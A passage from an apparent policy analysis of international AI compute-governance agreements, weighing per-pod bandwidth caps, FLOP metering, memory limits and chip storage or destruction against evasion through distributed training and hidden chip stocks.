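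Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. They conclude that controls on the quantity of computing power, such as export controls, remain important. This argument is strong when the aim is to keep chips away from someone, but it helps less with surplus chips that a country already owns, unless the agreement also reduces their number. Kryś and colleagues also suggest that export controls could cover links inside a server and chips' memory speed. Either restriction would slow inference, which an agreement of this kind is meant to preserve.

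Most of this debate comes from a small group. Scher and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft agreement, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from that work. O'Gara and colleagues list the right pod size and bandwidth limit as an open question. Ansari, who reviewed 20 kinds of hardware control, found no quantitative analysis of what limit would stop frontier training while allowing other high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart's example partly addresses this for running language models, but not for scientific simulations, which often need fast links between many chips.

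A more recent MIRI study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), finds that distributed training can cross proposed compute thresholds, though with a growing loss of efficiency.

### Limits on total computing power

An agreement can partly offset a cap's uncertainty with limits that don't depend on how chips communicate. The simplest is a limit on the number of chips. At the speed Meta achieved, 10,000 H100s can do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, whatever training method they use. But a chip limit alone can't enforce a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because about 80 H100s could reach it in a year, and a country needs far more chips than that to serve its users.

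Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose counting operations. A chip with a tamper-proof FLOP cap would stop after a set number of operations. Under a related scheme, offline licensing, the chip would need a new license from a regulator to continue. Better compression wouldn't help an evader get around either limit. But running a model uses operations too, and a pod of 128 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about seven months of steady work, so a simple count can't distinguish training from serving users.

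A more advanced design would give every intermediate result a receipt that records the computation that went into it. Inspectors could add up the receipts behind a finished model, even if an evader had split the work among many pods. No working version exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues think firmware could deliver offline licensing within a year, but with little resistance to tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering on new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years before enough chips have it.

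Barnett (2026), also writing for MIRI, considers in *The Closing Window* what governments could do if developers learned to train dangerous models across many small permitted clusters. One response is to cap the memory of any cluster that inspectors don't monitor. Applied to pods, such a cap would limit the size of the model that each pod can train alone, even with perfect gradient compression. It would not limit total computation, and evaders might still train large mixture-of-experts models by dividing the experts among pods.

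A memory limit would also hurt users who work with long texts. A pod with 1 TB could hold Llama 3.1 405B, but the remaining memory would fit the caches of only about four 100,000-token conversations. V3's cache is about a seventh of the size, so how much the limit hurt these users would depend heavily on the model.

If a memory limit wasn't enough, governments could reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters. Barnett notes that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already puts the limit at 16 H100s, and would restrict research that makes its rules harder to verify. A ban on research into distributed training could preserve the cap's margin for longer. But Barnett points out that companies and smaller groups are still publishing such research, and that AI systems able to do the research themselves would make a ban much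 less effective.

### Storage and destruction

Governments could also take the chips out of use, which Barnett describes as a last resort if nobody trusts the monitoring. They would switch the chips off or disconnect them, and inspectors from rival states would check that they have no power. The inspectors wouldn't need to know anything about training methods. But people would lose everything they use the chips for, which would make an agreement much harder to accept.

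The next table compares these options for a country with 128 pods. The training column for the example cap uses Scher and Thiergart's assumptions. The column after it assumes new methods remove all need for fast links.

| Measure | Large-scale training left now | If slow links stop mattering | Running existing models | To break out openly, a country must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1 Mb/s per pod | about 1% | 100% | mostly text | reset its network equipment |
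| Destroy 90% of chips, no cap | 10% | 10% | a tenth of capacity | replace the chips |
| Destroy 90% and cap the rest | about 1% | 10% | a tenth of capacity, mostly text | replace the chips and reset the network |
| Switch off all chips under inspection | none | none | none | switch them on |
| Destroy all chips | none | none | none | replace the chips |

If the cap works as intended, it restricts large training about as much as destroying 99% of the chips would, while leaving nearly all of them available for text. Unlike destruction, however, the cap relies on limits to what training methods can do. If the two were combined and the cap failed completely, the country would still have only a tenth of its former training capacity.

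Storing chips and destroying them protect equally well against secret improvements in training, but a country that leaves the agreement has to find new chips only if its old ones were destroyed. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, since only a few factories make advanced chips.

Neither storage nor destruction affects chips that a country has hidden. Even a small hidden stock becomes more useful over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a model of a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that this reduction is between 3-fold and 60-fold per year. Progress would offset the destruction of 90% of a country's chips in two years at the low end and in seven months at the high end. An agreement that leaves some chips in use would therefore also have to lower its thresholds repeatedly or restrict research on algorithms.

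A failure of the cap would also be hard to reverse. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few, and says nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Once an evader had trained a dangerous model, the cap would not stop them from running it, because the cap allows chips to be used for running models.
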